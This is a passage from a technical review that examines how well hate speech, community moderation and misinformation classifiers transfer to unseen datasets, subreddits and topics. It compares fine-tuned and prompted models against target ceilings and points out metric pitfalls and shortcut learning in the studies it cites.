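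The home scores are within about two points of each other. A developer choosing by home score would pick Jasper, but NV-Embed transferred better to every target. LAHN, an older contrastive method built on the smaller language model RoBERTa, had a home score of 80.58, less than a point below NV-Embed's. On ToxiGen it scored 64.49, more than 20 points below NV-Embed.

Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, found the same pattern among small models. They trained BERT and HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities, on IHC with six training objectives each. The twelve resulting detectors scored between 76.4 and 78.4 on IHC and between 55.9 and 65.2 on SBIC. The detector with the lowest IHC score had the highest score on DynaHate and came within 0.2 points of the highest on SBIC, so a developer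 who kept only the detector with the best IHC score for each model would have discarded it.

Their figures also show that the newer models have improved most at transfer. With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT scored 83.7 when trained and tested on SBIC, only about 3 points below NV-Embed. When trained on IHC and tested on SBIC, it scored 56.9, a drop of 26.8 points, compared with 10.1 for NV-Embed. The two studies prepared SBIC slightly differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Gröndahl and colleagues' finding that the choice of model matters little therefore still roughly holds when models are trained and tested on SBIC, but not for transfer.

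Cheremetiev and colleagues concluded that larger models transfer better. This was true of their four embedding models, but size alone does not explain how well a model transfers. They also fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen3, chat-style language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after averaging each model's internal representations into one embedding. Trained on IHC, these scored between 63.4 and 71.4 on ToxiGen, while the much smaller E5 scored 71.3. NV-Embed is built on a language model of similar size, Mistral 7B, but its makers trained it further to place similar texts close together, which may help it transfer. The training settings may also account for some of the difference, because Cheremetiev and colleagues adjusted the weights of the chat-style models in steps 30 times as large as those for the three smaller embedding models.

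### Probes, and the choice of ceiling

Cheremetiev and colleagues trained linear probes on NV-Embed embeddings and tested half of the possible pairs of training and test datasets. They trained on DynaHate and ToxiGen only to obtain ceilings, the scores of probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Trained on | IHC | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC | 79.83 | 72.68 | 65.61 | 76.57 |
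| SBIC | 63.59 | 85.62 | 66.64 | 76.98 |
| DynaHate | – | – | 83.49 | – |
| ToxiGen | – | – | – | 85.49 |

The drop from the home score can exaggerate a loss as well as hide one. The SBIC probe fell by 22.0 points when tested on IHC, about three times the 7.2 points that the IHC probe lost on SBIC. But even a probe trained on IHC scores only 79.83 on IHC. The transfer gaps are much closer, at 16.2 points from SBIC to IHC and 12.9 points from IHC to SBIC.

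SBIC has more than twice as many texts as IHC and a more even mix of hateful and harmless ones, but training on it brought almost no advantage in this comparison. The two probes scored within about a point of each other on both DynaHate and ToxiGen.

With IHC as the source, the fine-tuned detector narrowly beat the NV-Embed probe on IHC itself, and its lead was larger on ToxiGen, SBIC (4.3 points) and DynaHate (7.0 points). The transfer gaps alone don't show this. On DynaHate, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 17.9 points below the probe's own ceiling of 83.49 and 17.8 points below the fine-tuned detector's own ceiling of 90.39. A gap from a method's own ceiling estimates how much that method loses by training on a different dataset. To choose between methods, a moderator should compare their scores on the target, or measure both gaps from the same ceiling. Measured from 90.39, the probe's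 gap on DynaHate is 24.8 points.

### Tests with language models in 2026

A chatbot that classifies posts from a written instruction has no source dataset in the table, so its row has no diagonal cell. Its score can still be compared with the target ceiling. If it returns only "hate" or "not hate", ROC AUC can't be calculated because there are no probabilities. For this reason, Tonneau and colleagues reported only precision and recall for GPT-5.1.

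Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined both approaches. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter language model, on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets of hateful and otherwise harmful text. For each of nine test datasets, they then trained another copy without that dataset's training posts. This leave-one-out design replaces the many rows of the usual table with a single row, "trained on everything else", which is closer to how a developer with all the public data would train a detector. The model trained on all 36 datasets gives an approximate upper limit for the leave-one-out scores.

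Five of the test datasets include a yes-or-no question about whether a post is hateful, sexist or offensive. The table gives macro-F1 for those questions.

| Test dataset | Qwen3-4B, instruction only | Trained without this dataset | Trained on all 36 | GPT-5-mini, instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI18 (misogyny) | 59.8 | 78.4 | 81.0 | 70.9 |
| EDOS (sexism) | 66.7 | 76.0 | 83.7 | 73.0 |
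| HASOC19 (hate and offence) | 71.5 | 70.3 | 76.7 | 72.7 |
| HatEval (hate) | 58.1 | 52.5 | 56.8 | 66.8 |
| OffensEval20 (offence) | 80.8 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 89.7 |
| Mean | 67.4 | 73.2 | 78.2 | 74.6 |

Leaving the target dataset out of training lowered scores by 5.0 points on average. The average drop across all 17 tasks in the study was 13.9 points, because many of the other tasks need labels specific to one dataset. On the second part of HatEval, which asks for finer distinctions, the model scored 80.0 with HatEval's training posts and 29.3 without them. A detector can apply a general concept of hate to a new dataset far more easily than it can apply one research team's subcategories.

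GPT-5-mini, which Edman and colleagues did not train on any of these datasets, did slightly better on average than the model trained on the other datasets, but without HatEval the trained model leads by 78.4 to 76.6. The combined model, which serves as the ceiling, scored 56.8 on HatEval, below the 58.1 of the same model with no extra training. A likely cause is the mismatch between HatEval's official training and test labels. A researcher who finds a ceiling below the score of a model with no extra training should suspect a problem with the split before drawing any conclusion about transfer.

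*xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) limits what a detector can learn from its source dataset. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about each post, such as whether it targets a protected group and whether it is hostile to that group. A small decision tree, trained on the labelled source dataset, turns the answers into a verdict. Because the tree receives only these answers, it can't learn the source's vocabulary or topics. Fine-tuned models usually scored higher on the source dataset, though their lead was smaller with larger language models. On other datasets the checklist's scores fell less, and for several sources it matched or beat fine-tuning.

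In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested prompted models on four datasets: HateXplain, Davidson, Measuring Hate Speech (MHS), which contains social media posts, and HateBenchSet, which contains machine-written texts. They report F1 and macro-F1 separately, and the table gives F1. The last row is DeBERTa-v3, a small model with 184 million parameters, which they trained on 67,452 machine-written texts of their own.

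| Model | HateXplain | HateBenchSet | Davidson | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.6 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5 | 87.1 | 69.9 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 83.6 | 88.4 | 77.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79.1 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.4 | 87.8 | 80.2 | 72.2 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 71.3 | 88.9 | 78.8 | 70.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on HateXplain and the lowest on MHS, so a moderator could not rely on a single dataset to rank these models. The low scores on MHS have no clear explanation, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare them with those of detectors trained on MHS. The MHS annotations form a continuous scale of severity, which researchers have to divide into "hate" and "not hate", and a model that draws the line elsewhere will lose points even if it ranks the posts well. DeBERTa-v3 scored close to the large models without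 training on any of the four datasets, though it benefited indirectly from HateXplain, which Zhang and colleagues used to choose the rule that labelled its training texts.

Scores for the same dataset in different studies may not be comparable. GPT-5-mini scored 40.8 on HateXplain in tests by Edman and colleagues, while GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scored 79.3 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. Edman and colleagues kept all three of the dataset's labels, but Zhang and colleagues dropped the posts labeled "offensive", which removes the hardest decisions.

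They also tested the models on New-Wave Hate, a dataset covering topics that emerged after most hate speech datasets were collected. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.9 on anti-Asian hate, but only 29.8 on hate connected with masks and 27.1 on rhetoric about the US Capitol riot. Differing definitions of hate speech may explain part of this gap. Zhang and colleagues had language models label their training texts using a definition based on race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or origin. A model that applied this definition to New-Wave Hate would correctly leave out abuse about masks, but the dataset's labels would count that as an error.

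Many communities have too few labelled posts to train their own detector, which leaves no ceiling to compare an imported detector against. Tisha, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with Bangla in *Beyond Benchmarks*. BanglaBERT, a version of BERT for Bangla, scored an F1 of 91.4 on standard datasets, 75.3 on about 200 new posts from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and 63.4 on implicit hate. They describe this as a crisis of generalisation, but without a ceiling, the drop could also come from harder posts or less consistent labels. Running a strong prompted model on the same posts would help to separate these explanations. If it scored 90, the posts would clearly be classifiable and the imported detector would be at fault. A low score would settle little, because the prompted model might also be poor at Bangla. With only 200 posts, an accuracy of around 75% is also uncertain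 by about 6 points either way, so small differences between detectors would not be meaningful.

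## Testing a moderation model on communities it has never seen

Moderators of two subreddits can have opposite aims, whereas annotators of different hate speech datasets are all marking some version of hate. *Multilingual Content Moderation* (Ye, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of r/askdocs, where members come for medical advice, and r/bodyweightfitness, which prohibits it. Kachwala and colleagues point out that communities where artists show their work require the self-promotion that most subreddits remove as spam.

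A model that reads only the comment gives the same text the same score in every community, so when two subreddits disagree about a comment, the model is wrong in one of them, however good its training. To handle this concept shift, it needs information about the community, such as its name, its rules or its moderators' past decisions. A transfer score is hard to interpret unless researchers report which of these the model received.

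### How much norms differ

In 2018, Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a classifier for each of 100 subreddits and grouped the comments that moderators had removed. According to a summary by Ye and colleagues, the study found that norms against hate speech and personal attacks hold across Reddit, while norms against replying with a meme apply only in some groups of subreddits. A norm against offering commerce tips may apply in just one subreddit.

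A model should therefore do better on widely shared norms than on local ones. Kachwala and colleagues found this with GPT-5.2, even though they gave it each subreddit's rules. They paired every rule-breaking comment with an acceptable one from the same discussion, so the model could not tell them apart by topic. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments, both below the 50% baseline.

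Ye and colleagues tested whether a detector of offensive language could replace a moderator. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on OLID's tweets, where it reached a macro-F1 of 81.3. It did almost as well on Reddit comments that they had labelled for offensiveness by hand, scoring 79.2. Against moderators' decisions, it scored only 47.8. Moderators had removed fewer than 2% of the comments, and at that rate a detector that never flags anything would score about 49.5. The detector failed because offensiveness was a poor guide to what moderators removed. By the hand labels, about 72% of the removed comments were not offensive, compared with 80% of those that stayed up. For example, one removed comment on r/halo only expressed disappointment with a games console.

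Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Decoding the Rule Book* how much knowledge of a particular community improves a moderation model. They fine-tuned BERT separately on each of 97 subreddits and got an average F1 of 0.81. A single BERT model, trained on the combined comments of 60 subreddits with no indication of where each came from, averaged 0.73 on the same 97. Both figures may be inflated. The removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but the comments that stayed up all come from October and November 2016, so a model could separate the two groups partly by recognising news from those two months.

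Kim and colleagues also trained a model that estimates the probability that a short phrase will be removed in a given subreddit. "Russian" scored 0.96 in r/politics, where users were accusing each other of being Russian spies, and 0.56 on average elsewhere. "Holy shit" scored 0.51 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/history. Scores for "mod", short for moderator, ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. When the researchers used chatbots to help write 50 harmless comments containing "mod", 16 of 60 subreddit classifiers flagged all of them. A forum that adopted one of those classifiers would remove polite questions addressed to its moderators.

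### Training on one subreddit and testing on another

Researchers were testing classifiers on held-out communities before today's language models existed. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018), in *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, collected 13,924 comments under hateful YouTube videos and labelled whether each was counterspeech, meaning it opposed the hatred in the video. The videos attacked Jews, Black people or LGBT people. A classifier trained on comments about two of these groups and tested on the third scored an F1 between 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.71 when training and test comments came from all three.

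Mathew and colleagues call these results comparable. But about half the comments were counterspeech, so guessing would score around 0.5, and the held-out classifier lost roughly 30% to 45% of its advantage over guessing. Their "communities" are groups under attack, and all three share one definition of counterspeech, so the test is closer to a change of topic than to a move between forums with different rules.

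*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested moderation models on subreddits they were not trained on. Zhan and colleagues took 10,000 comments from each of 15 popular subreddits, half of which moderators had removed, and kept a fifth for testing. They fine-tuned three small language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-NeMo, on each subreddit, for 45 models in all. On their own subreddits, the Llama, Gemma and Mistral-NeMo models averaged 72.5%, 77.2% and 77.9% accuracy. Zhan and colleagues then ran the models on the other subreddits and discussed three of the target subreddits in detail.

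The table compares their results for imported models with two reference points. The target ceiling is the average accuracy of the three models trained on the target subreddit. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that never removes anything.

| Target | Average imported model | Best imported model | Target ceiling | GPT-4o, instruction only | Never removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/movies | 68.6 | 80 (from r/aww or r/nba) | 83.0 | 79.8 | 50 |
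| r/IAmA | 63.7 | 75 (from r/politics) | 78.4 | 72.5 | about 60 |
| r/askscience | 58.0 | 65 (from r/science or r/history) | 72.4 | 54.1 | 50 |

Imported models had lower raw accuracy on r/askscience than on the other two communities, but the average transfer gap was between 14 and 15 points on all three. r/askscience is harder to moderate by machine, even for models trained on it. Transfer may have been worst on r/IAmA. The precision and recall that Zhan and colleagues report there are consistent only if moderators had removed about 40% of the test comments, not half. A model that never removed anything would then be nearly 60% accurate, and the average imported model beat that by about 4 points.

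Zhan and colleagues emphasise the best imported models, which matched or beat GPT-4o on all three target communities. But for each target, they picked the best of 42 imported models by its accuracy on the target's own labelled comments. A new community has no labelled comments, so it can't choose a model this way. The average imported model beat GPT-4o only on r/askscience, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

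The models in that comparison also received different rules. GPT-4o was given the target subreddit's rules, while the imported models were given those of the subreddit they had been trained on, because Zhan and colleagues assumed that the target's were unavailable. Most subreddits publish their rules, so a moderator could easily supply them, and the results may understate what an imported model can do. *Asking For It* (Samory, Pamfile and colleagues, 2025) trains models with the community's full list of rules as part of the input, and reports that they generalise to communities and rules absent from the training data. However, the gain from rules is uncertain, because ChatGPT's F1 did not improve when Kim and colleagues added the official rules to its prompt.

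On r/AskReddit, models trained on other subreddits often beat the ones trained locally. The local models reached only 54.5%, 61.8% and 64.9%, and models from ten other subreddits did better than the local Llama and Gemma versions. A negative transfer gap like this reflects the local models' low scores more than any strength in the models from elsewhere. r/AskReddit covers every subject, and 8,000 training comments may be too few for a model to learn what its moderators object to.

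Inconsistent moderation can also lower the highest score a model can reach. r/changemyview asks members to award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and its moderators remove comments that misuse the symbol. Zhan and colleagues found test comments that the moderators had left up, although they had removed nearly identical ones in the training data. They judged that their models were right to flag the comments left up, but these flags counted as errors in the test.

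### Can similarity predict a good source?

A moderator without labelled comments cannot always find the best source by matching subject matter. The best models for r/askscience came from r/science and r/history, but the best models for r/movies came from a subreddit for cute animals and one for basketball.

Zhan and colleagues tested three possible guides: the relative number of subscribers, the similarity of the two subreddits' descriptions, and the similarity of their rules. They measured similarity by comparing text embeddings. For each target and each of the three language models, they calculated the correlation between each guide and accuracy across the 14 possible sources. Of the 135 correlations, four were positive and statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the seven or so expected by chance.

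So none of the three guides is reliable, but the tests could have missed a moderate effect. With only 14 sources, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to count as significant. For r/politics, similarity of rules correlated with accuracy at 0.42, 0.45 and 0.33 for the three models, none of which reached significance. The rules were also too recent, because Zhan and colleagues downloaded them from Reddit years after the moderators had made the decisions in the data.

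Models trained on r/changemyview, r/nba and r/movies transferred better on average than some others, with average scores between 64.6% and 67.8% across other subreddits. Zhan and colleagues suggest using them as "meta-experts". They are a reasonable default for a forum with no labels, though a few hundred of the forum's own moderated comments would be enough to compare the models directly.

### Combining several models

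A moderator could combine the votes of several models instead of choosing one source. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *MoMoE*, built such a system from seven source subreddits and tested it on 30 others. The system had no information about which subreddit a comment came from or what the rules there were.

The system contains several fine-tuned language models, called experts. One version has seven experts, each trained on one source subreddit, and the other has five, each trained on one type of violation, such as incivility or spam. To sort the training comments by type, Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-4o which rule each removed comment had broken and grouped the rules into five themes. They checked 140 of GPT-4o's answers and found 87% correct.

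For every new comment, the system first gives each expert a weight. One method trains a classifier to predict which source subreddit or type of violation a comment belongs to, and uses its probabilities as the weights. The other gives more weight to experts whose training comments have embeddings more similar to the new comment's. With both methods, the weights add up to 1, even for a comment unlike anything in the sources.

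The experts with the highest weights then vote. In a weighted vote, the system adds the weights of the experts that favour removal and removes the comment if the total exceeds 0.5:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K

Here w is an expert's weight, K is the number of experts voting, and v is 1 for a vote to remove and 0 for a vote to keep. An expert with a weight of 0.55 decides alone. One expert decided alone for about 73% of comments when the classifier set the weights of the subreddit experts. The alternative is a simple majority, in which every selected expert has one vote.

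The subreddit experts did best using the Mistral model and a simple majority vote, with an F1 of 0.72 across the 30 subreddits. The violation experts reached 0.67. One Mistral model trained on all seven sources together scored 0.66, GPT-4o-mini 0.57 and GPT-4o 0.52. F1 generally rose as more of the subreddit experts voted. Because the weights have no effect when all seven vote equally, the gain probably comes more from combining several predictions than from finding the expert that suits the comment.

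The subreddit experts' scores varied widely between targets. With a weighted vote, the Mistral version scored from 0.52 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.81 on r/Overwatch, a video game subreddit. The violation experts stayed between 0.66 and 0.72, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as steadier performance across communities.

That interpretation is doubtful because of the metric. Goyal and colleagues call it micro-F1, but their precision and recall figures show it is the F1 for removed comments only. In a test set where half the comments were removed, a system that removes everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on every subreddit. The next table gives the figures for the Llama version with similarity weights and a weighted vote. The accuracy column is calculated from precision and recall, assuming half the comments were removed.

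| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subreddit experts | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Violation experts | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| *Removes everything* | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The violation experts flagged about three quarters of all comments and were right only slightly more than half the time. A system that flags nearly everything will have a steady F1 across communities. The subreddit experts were about as accurate as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which flagged far fewer comments and made different mistakes. Moderators who review every flag might prefer the experts for their higher recall, but the GPT models' higher precision makes them better suited to automatic removal.

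ROC AUC gives better evidence that some of what the subreddit experts learned transferred, because flagging more comments cannot raise it. On r/Overwatch, the Mistral experts, voting by simple majority, reached 0.90, against 0.85 for the single model trained on all seven sources. On r/hillaryclinton, the scores were 0.71 and 0.66. Goyal and colleagues did not train models on the 30 targets, so there is no upper bound to compare these scores with. Kim and colleagues got an average F1 of 0.81 from local BERT models on subreddits from the same collection, which suggests that the best version of MoMoE falls about 0.1 short of a local model.

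MoMoE and SLM-Mod also share their data, the removals that Chandrasekharan and colleagues recorded between May 2016 and February 2017. That period included a US presidential election, when moderators of most subreddits were removing comments about Donald Trump. Because the data are from that period and cover only 100 of the largest subreddits, the two studies cannot show how well models would transfer between communities today or how they would perform on small forums.

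### Using a community's past decisions

*PluRule*, the collection by Kachwala and colleagues, covers far more communities. In October 2026, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) used it to compare written rules with past decisions. The paper tested two "System One" models, Jev and Laya, which read text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. For each comment, the model had to pick the broken rule or answer that none was broken. Some runs supplied the subreddit's rules, some supplied the five most similar comments its moderators had already ruled on, and some supplied both.

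The table gives the results for Jev, the stronger of the two, on 2,829 pairs of comments. GPT-5.2's figures come from Kachwala and colleagues.

| Model and information | All comments correct | Broken rule identified | Acceptable comments cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, rules only | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, rules and past decisions | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Jev, past decisions only | 58.3% | 26.5% | 90.0% |
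| GPT-5.2, rules and comment | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| *Always "no rules broken"* | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

Adding past decisions to the rules raised Jev's accuracy by 5.2 points. Accuracy was higher still with past decisions alone, but Jev identified fewer broken rules that way than with the rules alone. The higher accuracy is misleading because, in those runs, Jev could choose only "no rules broken" or a rule that appeared in the retrieved decisions. If none of the retrieved comments had broken a rule, "no rules broken" was the only possible answer, and it is correct for half of all comments.

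Past decisions helped more in subreddits that had more of them. In the six subreddits with the most data, which had between 687 and 1,583 pairs each, accuracy rose from 52.7% with rules only to 65.1% with rules and past decisions. Laya hardly benefited, with accuracy on the full test of 35.8% with rules only and 37.1% with both, well below what it would have scored by never finding a violation.

Many of the communities in the full test had no past decisions to retrieve. When a subreddit had only one pair, Kachwala and colleagues put it in the test set, and Mazzoni and Failla retrieved decisions only from the same subreddit's pairs in the training set. By the published counts, 1,128 of the 1,989 subreddits had no pairs in the training set, and they account for about 40% of the test pairs. If Jev gained nothing on those pairs, its gain on the rest was nearly 9 points.

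A new forum is in the same position as those 1,128 subreddits. Chandrasekharan and colleagues built Crossmod in 2019 for communities with little training data of their own. It gave their moderators signals based on moderation decisions from other communities. Mazzoni and Failla could test the same idea with Jev by retrieving similar comments from other subreddits whenever the target subreddit has none. Decisions from other subreddits would probably help with personal attacks and spam, but for rules that only one subreddit has, they could make the model perform worse than it does with the written rules alone.

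## Testing misinformation detectors on new topics and sources

Moderators can usually tell whether a post is abusive or off topic from its wording, the surrounding discussion and their forum's rules, but whether a claim is true depends on facts outside the text. For example, "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" has the same grammar, tone and subject as the correct sentence about Athens, so a reader has to know the answer or look it up to tell which is false.

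A detector that uses only the post itself has to rely on features that accompanied false claims in its training data, such as an excited tone or one publisher's habits. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Shortcuts can be useful, since the house style of a website that has invented stories for years is a fair reason for suspicion. But a detector that has learned the style will miss a false claim from a careful writer, and may flag accurate reports on subjects that were rare in its training data.

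### What a score of 99% measured

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited ISOT, a corpus of news articles on which other researchers have reported accuracies above 99%. All of its 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged.

Each article has a subject label, and no label is used for both real and fake articles. A classifier given only this label scored an F1 of 1.000. The text has cues that are almost as easy to use, such as the word "Reuters", which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. After a random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data.

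Removing these cues made little difference. A logistic regression on word counts, which did not use the subject label, scored 0.994 on the original text and 0.981 without the agency's name and the duplicates. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, and F1 was still 0.926. Headlines alone gave 0.927, and 543 training articles were enough for 0.933. The word "said" and the names of weekdays, both typical of newswire writing, were among the strongest signs of a real article. "Video" and "featured image" pointed to a fake one.

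To test new topics, Verma trained classifiers on Reuters stories about US politics and tested them on Reuters world news. The fake articles also came from different sections in training and testing. Another test used later articles. The table compares the best linear classifier with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. F1 is for the fake class.

| Test | Share fake | F1, linear | F1, DistilBERT | ROC AUC, linear | ROC AUC, DistilBERT |
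|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46% | 0.991 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Later articles | 11% | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| New topics | 12% | 0.807 | 0.259 | 0.987 | 0.965 |

Part of the fall in F1 on new topics comes from the smaller share of fake articles. When Verma resampled the real articles so that fake ones again made up 46%, the linear classifier's F1 recovered to 0.943. The rest of the fall comes from more classification errors, since the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.6% of real articles in the random test and 5.5% in the new-topic test. Average precision, which summarizes precision across all thresholds, also fell by 5.2 points. That figure mixes the two effects because average precision falls when fake articles become rarer, although Verma cites it as a loss that prevalence cannot explain.

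DistilBERT did much worse, labelling about 77% of the Reuters world news stories as fake. Even with the share of fake articles restored to 46%, its F1 was 0.689, little better than the 0.631 from flagging everything. A developer would have had no warning, because DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics. On the new topics, it still ranked most fake articles above most real ones. The best possible threshold would have raised its F1 there to 0.802, but finding that threshold requires labelled articles from those topics.

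Every publisher in ISOT supplies only real or only fake articles, so a rule that recognises publishers fits the labels as well as one that recognises falsehood. A larger model cannot solve this problem, because separating the two rules requires true and false articles from the same publisher. The test on later articles didn't reveal this problem, since the publishers kept the same habits throughout the period.

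Verma trained on all of ISOT and tested on 1,267 political statements from LIAR, a dataset that uses ratings by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. ROC AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57 for three models, and all of them were less accurate than always answering "real", which is correct for 56.4% of the statements. Verma did not train a model on LIAR, so we don't know how well one would do on the same statements. They average about 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, and a text-only detector trained on LIAR might also do poorly.

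### Reversing the cues

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used seven detectors to look for shortcuts in 14 public datasets and two new ones. They labelled each text by a feature that does not determine truth, such as positive or negative sentiment. They then built a training set in which, for example, the fake texts were negative and the real ones positive, and a test set with the pairing reversed. A detector that relied entirely on sentiment would get every test text wrong.

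The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on four of the datasets. In each cell, the first figure comes from a control with randomly chosen training texts and the second from the reversed test. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the wording is to a language model.

| Dataset | Sentiment | Style | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme (Twitter rumours) | 89.7 → 31.0 | 85.4 → 70.7 | 79.7 → 64.1 | 82.5 → 42.1 |
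| Gossipcop (celebrity news) | 47.6 → 57.1 | 82.5 → 70.0 | 88.2 → 85.3 | 79.1 → 25.6 |
| AntiVax (vaccine tweets) | 96.1 → 90.2 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 92.7 → 87.3 |
| COCO (COVID-19 conspiracy tweets) | 82.0 → 66.0 | 50.0 → 100 | 84.1 → 81.8 | 87.0 → 45.7 |

DeBERTa depended heavily on sentiment and perplexity for the Pheme rumours, but its scores on AntiVax barely fell in any test. The figures are rough, as a jump from 50% to 100% on COCO suggests that the test set was very small. The design is also deliberately harsh, because moving to a new community is more likely to weaken a link between sentiment and falsity than to reverse it. The scores therefore show which cues a detector uses, but not how accurate it would be on another forum.

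Wan and colleagues also had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite the texts to add a cue, such as simple words in one class and complex words in the other. When they reversed this pairing in the test, DeBERTa's average accuracy over the 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.4%. The accuracy of two language models that classified from an instruction, with no training on the datasets, hardly changed. These models were only 53.9% and 58.8% accurate on the original texts, so their accuracy had little room to fall, though Wan and colleagues call them robust.

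Wan and colleagues built two new datasets that require factual knowledge. They took questions with known answers, had Llama 3 invent a false answer to each, and turned both answers into statements, such as the true statement "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." The true and false statements therefore have nearly the same style. Detectors scored up to 39.8% lower on these datasets than on AntiVax, and only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Because Wan and colleagues' standard procedure is to train and test within one dataset, the low scores probably mean that the new datasets are hard even for detectors trained on them, not that the detectors transfer poorly. Training on more posts from the target dataset would help little if the posts do not contain the evidence needed to check the claims.

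As a remedy, they use a language model to rewrite every text before training and testing. The model paraphrases the text, summarises it, or replaces the suspected cue with a neutral version. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over the 16 datasets, which was 78.1% on the original texts.

| Planted cue | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3 | 38.8 | 44.1 | 29.9 |
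| Sentiment | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but these are relative to accuracies below 10%. The best result in the table is nearly 15 points below BERT's original score. Where the rewriting had not added an effective cue, the remedy lowered accuracy by a few points. It also cannot supply missing facts, since a paraphrase of the false claim about Thessaloniki is still false and shows no visible sign of being so.

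### Tests across datasets, events and platforms

Recent transfer results vary widely. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) trained classifiers on each of three text-and-image datasets and tested them on the other two. All six transfers fell short of the target ceiling by 8.3 to 36.3 points of macro-precision (precision averaged over the classes). *E-CaTCH* (2025) reports much better transfer between Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, and two other text-and-image datasets.

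| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 63.3% macro-precision |
| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 62.6% macro-precision |
| Fakeddit | India | 88.2% accuracy |
| Fakeddit | COVID-19 | 87.8% accuracy |
| India | Fakeddit | 89.5% accuracy |
| COVID-19 | Fakeddit | 89.1% accuracy |

Abdollahinejad, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *MOMENTA*, list E-CaTCH's accuracy on Fakeddit as 95.5%, so the transfer gap there is about 6 points. Accuracy alone is still weak evidence if one class is much larger than the other. *MOMENTA* uses "cross-dataset robustness" to describe its own model's scores of 90.5% to 96.5% on four datasets, but these don't measure transfer because each comes from that dataset's own test split, with a threshold tuned on the same dataset. Abdollahinejad and colleagues acknowledge that the model still needs tests on data unlike its training data.

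A classifier that gives every article the same label can also appear to transfer. In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model to separate propaganda about the war in Ukraine from mainstream reporting. It was 79.45% accurate on a random split and 20.54% accurate on unseen sources, where its F1 was zero. A model would get these scores by labelling every article propaganda in the first test and none in the second. Adding each article's genre, topic and persuasion techniques raised accuracy on unseen sources to 79.45%, which they present as greater robustness. But labelling every article from those sources propaganda would give the same accuracy and a slightly higher F1.

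*The Tag is the Signal* (Wang, Vu and Singhal, 2026) tests a detector on Telegram messages, with no web domain appearing in both the training and test data. A fine-tuned language model tags each message with its theme, the way it frames its claim, any call to action and the evidence it offers, and a logistic regression turns these tags into a risk score. On 65,933 messages, the method reached a macro-F1 of 0.821 and a ROC AUC of 0.864, ahead of classifiers that used word counts or sentence embeddings. Like the yes-or-no checklist for hate speech that Girón and colleagues tested, the tags keep the final classifier from learning one website's vocabulary. The score measures a message's credibility, so it could still be wrong about an accurate message written in a suspicious style.

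Test data from a new platform has usually been labelled under different rules. *FakeZero* cites a benchmark in which models tuned only on news articles lost up to eight F1 points on social media text, but either the new platform or the new rules can cause such a loss. Dividing one dataset by platform separates the two effects more cleanly. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) does this by training on the Twitter part of a rumour dataset and testing on the Reddit part.

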